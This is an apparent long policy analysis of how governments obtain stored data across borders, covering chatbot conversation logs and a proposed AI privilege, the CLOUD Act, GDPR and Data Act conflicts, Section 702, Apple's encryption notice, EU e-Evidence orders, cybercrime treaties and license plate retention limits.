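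In the second half of 2025, OpenAI gave governments content from 84 accounts. Such numbers are tiny for services with hundreds of millions of users, but they do not show which agencies asked or how many requests concerned immigration. They also cover only government requests, so they exclude the publishers' 20 million conversations.

### The argument for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an "AI privilege" in June 2025, when users learned that the company was keeping their deleted chats. He thought talking to an AI should be like talking to a doctor or a lawyer. People ask chatbots questions they would once have taken to a professional, often because they cannot afford one. A defendant who discusses his case with a chatbot because he cannot afford a lawyer may be creating evidence for the prosecution, though the same conversation with a lawyer would be confidential.

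Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, think that a defendant who uses an AI translator would lose attorney-client privilege under Rakoff's ruling. His remark that typing privileged information into Claude forfeits the privilege supports their view. But he also cited *United States v. Kovel* (1961) as precedent for treating an outside expert as a lawyer's agent, and the court in that case compared the expert to an interpreter. A court could protect the use of an AI translator on that basis without protecting everything people say to chatbots.

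Opponents of a general privilege answer that courts already compel records just as intimate, including emails, text messages, search histories and diaries, when the demand is valid. Wang's order for the 88 million logs also required OpenAI to hand over portions of the private journal of its president, Greg Brockman. It would be strange, they argue, to protect customers' chats with the company's software when his journal was not protected. The law professor Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quotes, argues that recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship" with someone who owes professional duties; a chatbot has no licence to lose for betraying a confidence.

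The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), which created a federal privilege for psychotherapy, is also hard to extend to chatbots. The Court thought the privilege would keep little evidence from courts, because without it patients would not speak openly and the evidence would never exist. Enormous numbers of people already confide in chatbots without any privilege. OpenAI has its own interest in a broad privilege, which could have kept the publishers from getting the logs they needed to prove their case against the company.

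The stronger proposal is narrower. Congress would amend the Stored Communications Act to cover chatbots expressly and require a warrant for conversations, whatever the company does with them. That would make OpenAI's policy a legal requirement for its competitors too, and investigators could still obtain evidence of serious crimes, as they did in Maine. A state could not achieve as much by itself. It could create an AI privilege for its own courts, but a federal grand jury could still demand the conversations, just as it could demand AI companies' safety reports.

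## US orders for data stored in other countries

American cloud companies often store their European customers' data in Europe, partly because the customers insist on it. Until 2018 it was unclear whether a US warrant could require the companies to hand over that data. The CLOUD Act, passed that year, established that it can. European law still restricts such transfers, however, so a company that complies with a valid US order may break European law.

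### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

In 2013, federal agents investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant under the Stored Communications Act for everything in one customer's Microsoft account. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to retrieve the emails from its data centre in Dublin. A trial court held the company in contempt.

The parties disputed whether a warrant for emails works like a search warrant or a subpoena. An ordinary search warrant lets officers enter a place, and an American judge cannot authorise a search in Ireland. A subpoena requires a person to produce requested material he controls, wherever he keeps it. The government argued that this warrant worked like a subpoena because Microsoft's staff could fetch the emails without an agent going to Dublin. The Second Circuit disagreed in 2016, reasoning that the act's warrant rules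 exist to protect users' privacy and that Congress had not meant them to apply abroad.

The Second Circuit's ruling gave companies a good deal of control over what investigators could get, since moving a customer's data to another country could put it out of reach. Google's systems split some users' data and moved the pieces between countries automatically. Several judges outside the circuit declined to follow the ruling.

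The U.S. Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in *United States v. Microsoft Corp.* in February 2018. Congress passed the CLOUD Act the next month, and the government then obtained a new warrant. Because the two sides had nothing left to dispute, the Court set aside the Second Circuit's judgment without deciding whether the Stored Communications Act of 1986 covered data stored abroad.

### How a demand works

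A single sentence in the U.S. Code requires a provider to preserve or disclose communications and customer records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. The rule applies the orders already available under the Stored Communications Act to data held abroad, and creates no new kind of order.

An American court must first have jurisdiction over the provider. It has jurisdiction over companies based in the United States and may have it over foreign companies that do enough business there. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, a paper by the law firm CMS, warns that a European company selling to American customers could be subject to US jurisdiction. It also cites a Dutch government cybersecurity paper suggesting that employing Americans who can open the data might be enough, presumably because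 a court could order those employees to retrieve it.

For a US order to reach data, the provider must also control it. An American parent company usually controls what its European subsidiary stores, because it can tell the subsidiary to hand the data over. Courts disagree about whether control requires a legal right to the data or only the practical ability to get it. Storing data in Europe gives little protection by itself if engineers in the United States can retrieve it. Some "sovereign cloud" services try to prevent that access.

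As with chatbot accounts, the type of legal process required depends on the data, but a foreign customer has a weaker claim than an American one to a warrant for content. Companies insist on a warrant for content even where the Stored Communications Act allows a subpoena, relying on *Warshak*'s reading of the Fourth Amendment. But in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. A European city would struggle to invoke the amendment, so the city's protection depends largely on the provider's policy and the Justice Department's practice of seeking warrants for content.

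A judge may forbid the provider to tell the customer about the order. The CLOUD Act still lets the provider notify a designated authority in a "qualifying" foreign country if the customer lives there or is one of its nationals. To qualify, a country must give providers chances to object similar to those in US law. It must also have an executive agreement with the United States, under which each side's authorities can send orders directly to the other's providers. Britain has such an agreement, but the EU does not. The EU's talks with Washington were well advanced before 2025 and are now frozen, according to *Sovereignty without borders*, a paper from DFRLab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank.

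### Two ways to object

The act also created a motion to quash for providers facing conflicting laws in two countries. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* limits the motion to the contents of communications and requires the provider to file within 14 days of receiving the demand, unless the government or the court allows longer. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking a qualifying country's law.

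The judge may cancel or narrow the demand only after finding that disclosure would break that law and that the interests of justice favour cancelling or narrowing it. The judge considers factors including each government's interests, the penalties the provider faces, its ties to the United States, the importance of the data to the investigation and whether investigators could get it another way. While the motion is pending, the provider must preserve the data but normally need not produce it. The customer has no right to file the motion.

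The EU has no executive agreement with the United States, so a provider cannot use this motion to argue that EU law forbids disclosure. It can still rely on comity, the common-law principle that courts should respect other countries' laws and interests, because the CLOUD Act left that principle intact. The leading case is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), in which French aircraft makers argued that French law barred them from giving documents to an American court. The Supreme Court held that the French law did not take away the court's power to order disclosure, and that judges should weigh factors much like those later listed in the CLOUD Act, including how specific the request is and whether the information originated in the United States. A company that loses may still escape the heaviest sanctions if it tried in good faith to comply and faces severe punishment abroad.

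CMS knows of no cloud provider that has had to argue comity in court, but banks have, and they have often lost. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld contempt findings, with fines of $50,000 a day, against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records for an investigation into North Korean financing. The banks said Chinese law barred them from complying. The government had persuaded the trial judge that requesting the records through the mutual legal assistance treaty between the US and China would be futile. A provider with data in Germany or France would have a better argument, because those countries do answer treaty requests, though slowly.

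### European restrictions on the handover

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's or agency's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article does not rule out the regulation's other grounds for sending data abroad, and companies have long disagreed about how much this permits.

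The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), which give the shared view of the EU's data protection regulators, state that a foreign request is never a sufficient reason for disclosure. A company in the EU needs a legal basis for disclosing the data and a separate permitted ground for transferring it out of the EU. If a treaty provides for cooperation between governments, the company should generally refer the foreign authority to its own national authorities. A company that only stores data for a customer must promptly tell the customer about the request and follow the customer's instructions, unless EU or national law forbids telling the customer.

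Without a suitable international agreement, a company has few legal grounds under the GDPR for sending data to the US in response to an order. It might claim a legitimate interest in complying, but only in exceptional circumstances, and the European Data Protection Board has said in one earlier situation that people's rights outweighed a company's interest in avoiding foreign penalties. The GDPR also has special exceptions, for example for important reasons of public interest, but the board interprets them narrowly and thinks they suit mainly occasional transfers. In 2019 the board and the European Data Protection Supervisor wrote that the lawfulness of such transfers "cannot be ascertained" unless an international agreement makes a CLOUD Act warrant enforceable, as quoted by JD Supra.

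In the most likely case, American authorities serve the order on a parent company in the United States, and the parent asks its European subsidiary for the data. Under the guidelines, Article 48 does not apply here because nobody in the EU has received a foreign order. The subsidiary still needs a legal basis and a ground for sending the data. The board suggests that an adequacy decision, a European Commission finding that a country protects personal data well enough, may supply the ground. The United States has one for companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. That decision's future is uncertain because it relied on the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, and the Supreme Court has since given the president more power to remove commissioners. DFRLab reports that the board has asked the European Commission to assess the effect.

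A separate EU law, the Data Act, covers non-personal data, such as hourly traffic counts or the settings of a city's cameras. Article 32, in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, requires cloud providers to take adequate measures against foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. As under the GDPR, a foreign order is enforceable only through an international agreement. Where there is none and compliance would risk breaking European law, the provider may hand over the data only if three conditions hold:

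- The foreign legal system requires the order to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific.
- A foreign court can review the provider's objections.
- That court has the power to take European legal interests into account.

An American warrant might well meet these conditions. It must describe its target, a judge can hear objections, and comity lets the judge weigh European interests. The Data Act is therefore less of a barrier than its opening words suggest. The provider may ask a national authority whether the conditions are met and may refuse the demand if it gets no answer within a month, though the warrant may require compliance sooner. According to *International governmental access to data*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider that thinks the order may affect national security or defence must ask the authority, and the answer on that point is binding.

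The provider must also tell its customer about the demand before complying, except while secrecy is necessary to protect a law enforcement operation. That exception will probably cover many American warrants.

### A warrant for a European city's plate reads

Suppose a Belgian city uses license plate readers to enforce a low-emission zone and stores the data in Frankfurt with the European subsidiary of an American cloud company. Federal prosecutors in New York are investigating a smuggling ring and want records of one car's movements over two weeks.

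The prosecutors could ask the city through Belgium's treaty with the United States. Justice Department guidance from 2017 advises them to approach an organisation directly, where practical, before going to its cloud provider. But a treaty request may take months, and they may not want anyone in Belgium to know about the investigation. So they persuade a judge that the reads will probably contain evidence of a crime, obtain a warrant with a secrecy order, and serve both on the parent company.

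The warrant covers the reads if the parent's engineers can retrieve them or the parent can order the subsidiary to do so. The parent can argue that the warrant is too broad, although a request for one car over two weeks is fairly narrow. It can also ask the prosecutors to use the treaty. If they refuse, the parent has to ask the judge to weigh Belgian, German and EU interests under ordinary comity, because the statutory motion is unavailable.

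In Europe, the license plate reads are personal data because the authorities can trace each plate to a registered keeper. As the city's processor, the subsidiary should tell the city about the demand and follow its instructions, but the parent is under an American order not to reveal the demand. If the subsidiary sends the reads anyway, it goes beyond what the city hired it to do and may become legally responsible for the disclosure. GDPR fines for unlawful transfers can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

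An American judge weighing comity would ask how likely such a fine is. Kenneth Propp, a former legal counsellor at the US mission to the EU, thinks the Data Act's restriction has not been notably effective in practice (Propp (2026), in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act*). If regulators seldom punish providers for obeying foreign orders, a provider has little evidence to show the judge that a fine is likely. I think the company in this example would probably have to produce the reads, and the city might learn of it only after the secrecy order expired.

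The result would change if the prosecutors served someone else.

| Who receives the US order | Can an American court enforce it? | Does Article 48 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The American parent company | Yes, if the parent controls the data | No, but the subsidiary needs a legal basis and a transfer ground |
| The European subsidiary | Only if the court has jurisdiction over the subsidiary | Yes |
| A European provider with American customers | Possibly, depending on its business in the United States | Yes |
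| The city itself | Very unlikely | Yes, though a treaty would normally govern the request |

If the city's police collected the reads to investigate crime, a separate EU directive on police data, rather than the GDPR, would govern the city's use of them. US law would apply in the same way.

### Microsoft's testimony and the OVHcloud order

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but added that this had never happened.

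European politicians who want to stop buying American cloud services often cite his answer. It was legally unremarkable, since no company can honestly give that guarantee if it can read the data and an American court can order it to produce them. The second half of his answer attracted less attention, although it is more relevant to how much risk French public bodies have actually run.

Propp reports that in 2026 the Dutch government blocked an American company from buying the Dutch firm that runs the country's national ID system, citing the CLOUD Act. The case shows why ownership matters under the control test, since the sale would have given the system an American parent even if its servers and staff had stayed in the Netherlands.

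A Canadian case shows that customers who buy from a European company can still face foreign orders for their data. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police wanted subscriber and account data linked to four internet addresses for a criminal investigation. The data was on servers in France, Britain and Australia owned by OVHcloud, a French company that many Europeans see as an alternative to American providers. On 19 April 2024 an Ontario court issued a production order to OVH's Canadian subsidiary, bypassing the treaty between Canada and France.

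OVH argued that the subsidiary had no access to the data, which other companies in the group held, and that disclosure would break French law. On 25 September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey ruled that OVH must hand over the data. CMS reports that the company applied for judicial review.

The Canadian order went further than the usual CLOUD Act demand in one respect. A parent can normally instruct its subsidiary, but a subsidiary has no comparable power over its parent or sister companies, so the case for control was weaker than it was for Microsoft and its Dublin data centre. However, the police asked only for account data, not the contents of anyone's files.

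European governments claim similar powers. Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain can compel companies to produce evidence held abroad, according to Propp, and a 2019 British law lets courts order people outside the country to produce electronic data. OVH has publicly acknowledged that it complies with the CLOUD Act and similar foreign laws. A city that wants to avoid every foreign order would need a provider with no significant business abroad, and few of the larger providers meet that condition.

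### General exposure or a limited tool

Many European officials see the CLOUD Act as a constant risk to all data that American companies hold. According to Propp, the European Commission cited the act when it proposed new cloud legislation in June 2026. The American companies Microsoft, Amazon and Google control more than 70 percent of the European cloud market. These officials worry less about how many warrants are issued than about a foreign government deciding when to use them. European customers cannot vote for that government, have no part in the American court case and may never hear about the demand.

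CMS argues for the narrower reading. A warrant must be specific, so investigators cannot use one for bulk collection. The act does not require a provider to decrypt data it cannot read. Federal prosecutors must get approval from the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs before seeking data held abroad. CMS thinks the government has so far avoided targeting European companies' data.

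The published figures support the second view, at least for large organisations. In the second half of 2024, Microsoft received 173 requests from law enforcement worldwide for the data of business and public-sector cloud customers. It gave American authorities content belonging to five such customers who were outside the United States and whose data was stored abroad. None of the five was in the EU or the European Free Trade Association, which includes Norway and Switzerland. Amazon reports that, since it began counting in 2020, it has given the US government no business or government customer's content that its cloud division stored outside the United States.

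These counts cover only content, so they would miss a subpoena for the names and login times of a city's users. They also exclude ordinary consumers, whose email and chatbot accounts are more often the targets of criminal investigations. Microsoft's figures predate the second Trump administration, which has been much readier than its predecessors to demand data from unwilling American states.

The phrase "criminal investigations" fits demands for content, but agencies can also use administrative subpoenas to get basic account details in civil cases. The compulsion rule is not limited to serious crime. State and local authorities can also use it, and the Justice Department's approval step does not bind them.

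I think the narrower reading describes past practice better, but the law itself fits the broader one. American policy is the main limit on demands for European public bodies' content, and an administration can change it without Congress. A city that stores parking records may reasonably accept that risk, but one that stores face matches of political demonstrators has more reason to plan for such a demand, even if it is rare.

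### Foreign intelligence under section 702

American intelligence agencies have a separate power that does not require suspicion of a crime. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let them collect the communications of non-Americans whom they reasonably believed to be abroad, and compel American communications and cloud companies to help. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that a special court reviewed the government's general procedures, but not individual targets, and could authorise collection for up to a year. The statutory motion to quash does not apply, although a company can challenge a directive in the special court. Companies' counts of law enforcement requests do not include this collection.

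Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. The court reportedly approved a new one-year authorisation in March, and the law keeps existing orders in force until they run out. Companies must still obey the orders, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the orders allow collection until 17 March 2027. If Congress does nothing by then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent.

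In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702, and by 18 November it was still undecided whether the annual defence bill would include it (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026)). Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress sits in January. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics insist on a warrant requirement for searches of the collected data for Americans' communications, which would not protect a European city.

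## Treaties and direct orders between countries

The New York prosecutors who wanted a Belgian city's plate reads could have asked Belgium for them, but a warrant against an American parent company was faster and more discreet. Other routes require the consent of the country where the data or its holder is located. That country can approve each request separately or sign an agreement that lets foreign authorities request data directly from its companies. Over half of criminal investigations now involve a cross-border request for electronic evidence, according to Europol's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges*.

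Suppose police in an American city run a photograph from a demonstration through face-recognition software and get the name of a French student. A city ordinance allows such searches only for violent crimes, forbids sharing the results with immigration authorities and requires police to delete each match after 30 days. The police keep the match in their account with an American cloud company. The student has since gone home to Lyon, where an investigating judge suspects him of burning a police car and wants the match as evidence.

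| Route | Who issues the demand | Who reviews it on the other side | Time | Offences | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | A prosecutor or judge, through a government office | The other government and usually a judge | Often many months | Most crimes, depending on the treaty | Security and other essential interests, political offences, sometimes the lack of a matching offence |
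| US agreements with Britain and Australia | Police or intelligence agencies, with independent review at home | Nobody, unless the provider objects | Usually days or weeks | Maximum sentence of at least three years | The order falls outside the agreement |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | A judge, or a prosecutor for basic account details | For some orders, an authority in the provider's host country | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | For content, mainly a maximum sentence of at least three years | Privilege, press freedom, a manifest breach of rights, an earlier trial, no matching offence |
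| Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention (four parties in June 2026) | Police, prosecutors or judges | For account details, often nobody | About 30 days for account details | Any crime with electronic evidence | The provider may decline, which sends the matter to its government |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime (not in force) | A government office | The other government and usually a judge | No fixed limit | For electronic evidence, a maximum sentence of at least four years | Sovereignty, security, conflict with domestic law, suspected persecution |

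### Asking the other government

Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, the French judge sets out the facts, the suspected crime and the evidence he needs. The French justice ministry sends the request to the US Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which checks it against the treaty. If the evidence requires a court order, a federal prosecutor asks an American judge for one. To get the contents of someone's email account, the prosecutor needs a warrant based on probable cause. Foreign investigators often struggle to meet this standard because their own law requires less. American officials then pass on the relevant material.

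A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer treaty requests. DFRLab still describes the process as taking months, too slow for a fast-moving investigation.

A federal judge might have to approve the French request, and the United States could insist that France use the match only in the arson case. But the city's ordinance is not a ground for refusal. The national government made the treaty, and its officials decide whether to object. The city could claim that a court order requiring it to search its files is commandeering, but that argument is no more settled here than it is against an immigration subpoena.

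The 30-day deletion rule might help more, because the police would normally have erased the match long before a formal request reached them. However, France and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime with 82 parties. The treaty lets France ask the United States to have the data preserved for at least 60 days while France prepares its formal request. The deletion rule would then protect the student only if the police erased the match before France asked for it to be preserved.

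The Budapest Convention also lets police obtain stored data directly from someone in another member country who has the legal authority to release it and agrees to. An American police chief could perhaps send the match to police in Lyon on an informal request, since the ordinance forbids sharing only with immigration authorities. A city that wants to control foreign access also needs a rule on sharing with foreign police.

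### Why American companies refuse foreign warrants

If the French judge wanted the student's emails instead, a French warrant served on an American provider would conflict with the Stored Communications Act. The act forbids companies that serve the public from disclosing the contents of communications unless an exception applies, and the exception for warrants covers only those from American courts. The provider could therefore break American law by obeying a valid French order against a French suspect in France.

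The ban does not stop a company from giving a foreign government non-content data, such as a user's name or login times. The customer can also consent to disclosure, so the city, as the cloud company's customer, is the more obvious place to ask for the face match.

The CLOUD Act also lets the US lift this ban for countries that sign an executive agreement with it. The US attorney general must certify that the other country's law adequately protects privacy and civil liberties, and Congress then has 180 days to reject the agreement. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024.

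### Orders from Britain and Australia

British orders under the agreement are issued under British law. A minister signs an interception warrant and a senior judge reviews it. For stored data, a court can order a provider to produce it, normally within seven days. A British government office checks that the order meets the agreement's terms and sends it to the American provider. The provider sends the data straight back, and no American judge sees the request. Australia has a similar system, in which a judge or tribunal member issues an "international production order" and a government office checks it.

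The agreement requires an order to identify a specific person, account or device and to be based on credible facts. If the provider thinks an order violates the agreement, it can complain to the British office and then to the Justice Department, which can decide that the agreement does not cover the order. The American ban on disclosure would then apply again.

Britain may not target American citizens or permanent residents anywhere in the world, anyone located in the United States, or American companies and public bodies. The United States may not target people in Britain but may target Britons elsewhere. These protections depend mainly on who the target is and where they are now, and much less on where the data was gathered.

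British detectives could not use the agreement to order the face match from the police department's cloud account, because that account belongs to an American public body. But if the student's lawyer had emailed him a copy, Britain could seek it from his American email provider. He is neither American nor in the United States, so the agreement would not protect him, and the ordinance that governed the original record would not apply to the copy.

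The Justice Department told Congress in November 2024 that Britain had sent American providers 20,142 requests in about two years, nearly all for wiretaps. The United States had sent British providers 63. The imbalance is unsurprising, since the largest providers are American and already have to obey American warrants.

A participant in a DFRLab workshop called the agreement heavily used and highly valuable, though not the "silver bullet" its negotiators had expected. Its limits on investigating the other country's nationals had seemed minor but proved difficult in practice. Those limits are also its main safeguard for people whose data foreign police want.

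### Britain's order to Apple

An executive agreement gives investigators access to data that a provider can read. Some of Apple's iCloud customers use Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys for their backups on their own devices. Apple cannot read those backups, so a British warrant for them would produce only encrypted data.

In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave Apple a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to comply with warrants. The notice covered iCloud backups worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. British law forbids companies to reveal such notices, but *The Washington Post* reported this one in February. Apple withdrew its encrypted iCloud setting from British users the same month and challenged the notice in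 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases.

Britain's notice to Apple rested on British law, not on its CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Under the Act, an executive agreement cannot require providers to be able to decrypt data or prevent them from decrypting it, so each country can make its own rules about encryption. Britain could use the agreement to serve a warrant for backups that Apple could already read, but not to require Apple to make other backups readable.

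The American objection was stronger where the notice affected Americans. The agreement bars Britain from targeting them, but weakening the encrypted backups worldwide would have exposed their data too. It is doubtful that the notice broke the agreement, because the ban on targeting covers orders for data, and the notice did not request any. No court decided the point. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review and announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data, according to JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*.

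Britain then issued a second notice that covered only British users. This largely removed the conflict with the agreement, which allows Britain to target people in Britain. Apple's first case ended in October 2025, and Apple filed a new complaint in July 2026 (CyberInsider's *Apple challenges new UK demand to access encrypted iCloud data*).

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected the government's policy of neither confirming nor denying the notice, and stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The judges thought that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They did not decide whether the notice was lawful. The hearing on that question is due in the first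 half of 2027.

The government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help investigators. Apple says it has never built a backdoor and never will. Both statements can be true, because Apple seems to have complied by withdrawing the stronger encryption instead of breaking it. Investigators can now get a British customer's backups with a warrant, while American customers can still use the stronger encryption.

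### Europe's ten-day orders

Judges in the European Union can now get data from providers in another member state with almost no involvement from that state's government. According to *EU e-Evidence* (Judge-Raza, 2026), the e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026 and lets authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce or preserve data, wherever it is stored. The regulation also covers companies outside the EU that have many users there or aim their services at EU countries, and these companies must appoint a representative to receive orders. Its definition of a provider includes many services that store or process users' data, so it probably covers chatbot companies as well as cloud companies.

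The provider must preserve the requested data immediately and deliver it within ten days, or within eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety or to critical infrastructure. If the provider refuses without a good reason, the country that hosts its representative can enforce the order and fine the provider up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover. Prosecutors can order basic account details for any crime, but only a judge or court can order content.

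The authority that issues the order must tell the person whose data it wants, but can delay this to protect the investigation. EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings* explains that the person can challenge the order in a court of the issuing country. For some orders, an authority in the provider's host country receives a copy and can refuse on the grounds in the table above. That authority gets no copy if the crime took place in the issuing country and the person lives there.

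In the Lyon case, the judge could not use this procedure for the city's face match, because the regulation allows an order for data that a provider stores for a public authority only if that authority is in the issuing country. He would have to go back to mutual legal assistance.

If a private stadium had run the face match and stored it with the same cloud company, he could order the company's European representative to hand it over. The host country would get no copy of the order, because the crime took place in France and the student lives there. The stadium might not learn of the order either, because a judge can ask the cloud company not to tell its customer about it. The cloud company would be the only outside party able to object.

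The company could argue that the Stored Communications Act prohibits it from handing over content. Under Article 17 of the regulation, it must object within ten days, and if the judge upholds the order, a French court decides. The court weighs the other country's interests, each country's connection to the case and the penalties the company faces. It cannot excuse the company from complying merely because the data is in the United States. An American state's law on biometric data might count as a conflicting obligation, but the city's ordinance would not, because it binds only the city's police.

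Most participants at the DFRLab workshop thought Article 17 would be weak, and courts have yet to show how they will weigh the factors. American judges use a similar balancing test when an American order conflicts with European law. In both cases, therefore, a court in the country seeking the data decides the conflict.

A European order to preserve data does not conflict with the American ban on disclosure, because the company only has to keep the data. It must do so for 60 days, which the authority can extend by 30. If the authority formally requests the data in that time, including under a mutual legal assistance treaty, the company must keep it until the request is settled. The judge could have the stadium's record preserved within days and then wait months for an American warrant.

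For a while, the system will work better in some countries than in others. In March 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against 22 member states that had not fully adopted the national rules needed for providers to appoint representatives. Ireland, where most of the large American technology companies have their European headquarters, passed its law only on 15 July. Authorities had begun issuing orders by late September, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026).

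### Why the EU and the United States have no agreement

An executive agreement would resolve most of the conflict. It would lift the American ban for orders that met the agreement's terms, and it would give American orders the international agreement that Article 48 of the GDPR requires. The EU and the United States have been discussing one on and off since 2019.

The obstacles are now mainly political. DFRLab reports that participants in its workshops traced the loss of trust to early 2026, when the Trump administration's demands for control of Greenland changed how European governments saw the United States. Other grievances included American complaints that Europe's online safety laws amount to censorship. A joint meeting of justice and interior ministers planned for June disappeared from the official calendar without explanation. Microsoft supported the paper, and companies subject to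 both legal systems have an interest in a deal, but the paper's account is consistent with Propp's report that talks stalled under the second Trump administration.

The paper blames a lack of American interest more than European reluctance. That is plausible because Europe needs an agreement more than the United States does. American prosecutors can already order American companies to produce data stored in Europe, while European prosecutors who want content from the same companies usually have to wait for American authorities. A deal would give the United States more legal certainty and Europe access it does not have now.

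### A protocol for account details

The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention is a more modest solution that includes the United States. It would let authorities in one country directly order a provider in another to disclose subscriber information, such as the name and address behind an account. If the provider declined, the authorities could ask its government to enforce the order. They could also ask that government to enforce orders for traffic data, which records when and with whom someone communicated. Countries that join can require companies on their territory to tell the government about direct orders.

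The protocol needs five parties to take effect. On 2 June 2026 it had four (Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia) and 48 other signatories, including Britain and the United States, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

The protocol's direct route would mostly not cover a face match, because the image and the suggested name are content. An investigator could use the protocol to identify an account holder but would need ordinary mutual assistance to see the match itself. In an emergency that puts someone's life or safety at immediate risk, however, the protocol provides a faster way to request stored content. Local rules on face recognition would have no formal role in either case.

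### The UN convention

The United Nations adopted its Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, after a process that Russia began. Ninety-six countries have signed it, including Britain, Canada and Australia, but not the United States. It has only three of the 40 ratifications it needs, Propp reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). Those came from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam between February and April 2026 (Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). Russia planned to submit the convention to its parliament by the end of the year, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

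The convention requires countries to help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, not just hacking. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)* describes a serious crime as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. An offence can therefore qualify because of the sentence set by the requesting country's own law. A government that punishes insulting the president with five years in prison could ask another member for a face match that identifies a protester.

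The other country can refuse if the act is not a crime under its own law, if its data protection rules forbid the transfer, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request aims to punish someone for political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. These safeguards depend on the officials who apply them. A government that shares the requesting government's view of protesters could send the match without breaking the convention, and a city in that country would have no separate right to object.

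The Lyon judge could not use the convention for his request because France has signed but not ratified it and the United States has not signed it. Even if both countries joined, the request would go through much the same national offices as it does now, and the city's ordinance would still not be a ground for refusal.

Some governments already want to extend the convention. China has proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI, while Russia's draft covers extremism and public disorder and would add powers such as electronic surveillance, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). The EU and Britain want proof that existing treaties leave a gap before anyone adds offences. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate such a protocol. If countries agreed on a longer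 list of crimes, it would be harder for one of them to refuse a request because its own law has no matching offence.

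## Collecting less and deleting sooner

Police cannot hand over a face match they have erased, whether the demand is a subpoena, a warrant or a treaty request. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), a dispute over a tax summons for company records, the Supreme Court recognised that people can answer a contempt charge by showing that they cannot comply. They must bring evidence, and should raise the point when the agency first asks a court to enforce its demand. A city that relies on deletion therefore needs a written schedule and proof that its systems, backups and vendor follow it.

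### What each limit leaves

The example city's 50 cameras make 200,000 reads a day. The table shows how many reads the city would hold at any time under different limits, and how many of those would be of a single car that passes six cameras a day.

| Limit | Where it comes from | Reads held | Sightings of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | New Hampshire, for readers on police vehicles | About 400 | Usually none |
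| 48 hours | S.T.O.P.'s proposal for New York | 400,000 | 12 |
| 7 days | Flock's announcement of August 2026 | 1.4 million | 42 |
| 21 days | Connecticut, and Washington for most reads | 4.2 million | 126 |
| 30 days | A common choice in city policies | 6 million | 180 |
| 150 days | Arkansas | 30 million | 900 |
| 5 years | Alabama | 365 million | About 11,000 |

The three-minute figure is an average. The cameras make an average of about 139 reads a minute over a whole day, and more at rush hour. The car's six reads would exist for a total of 18 minutes a day, so if a demand arrived at a random moment, there would be about a 1 percent chance that one of them existed.

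A state's legal limit on how long data can be kept can easily become the period that cities actually use. Flock Safety's *Flock Aligns License Plate Reader Technology with State-Specific Legal Frameworks* (2026) explains that, where necessary, the company sets retention to match the state's legal maximum. A city that wants a shorter period has to ask the company for it.

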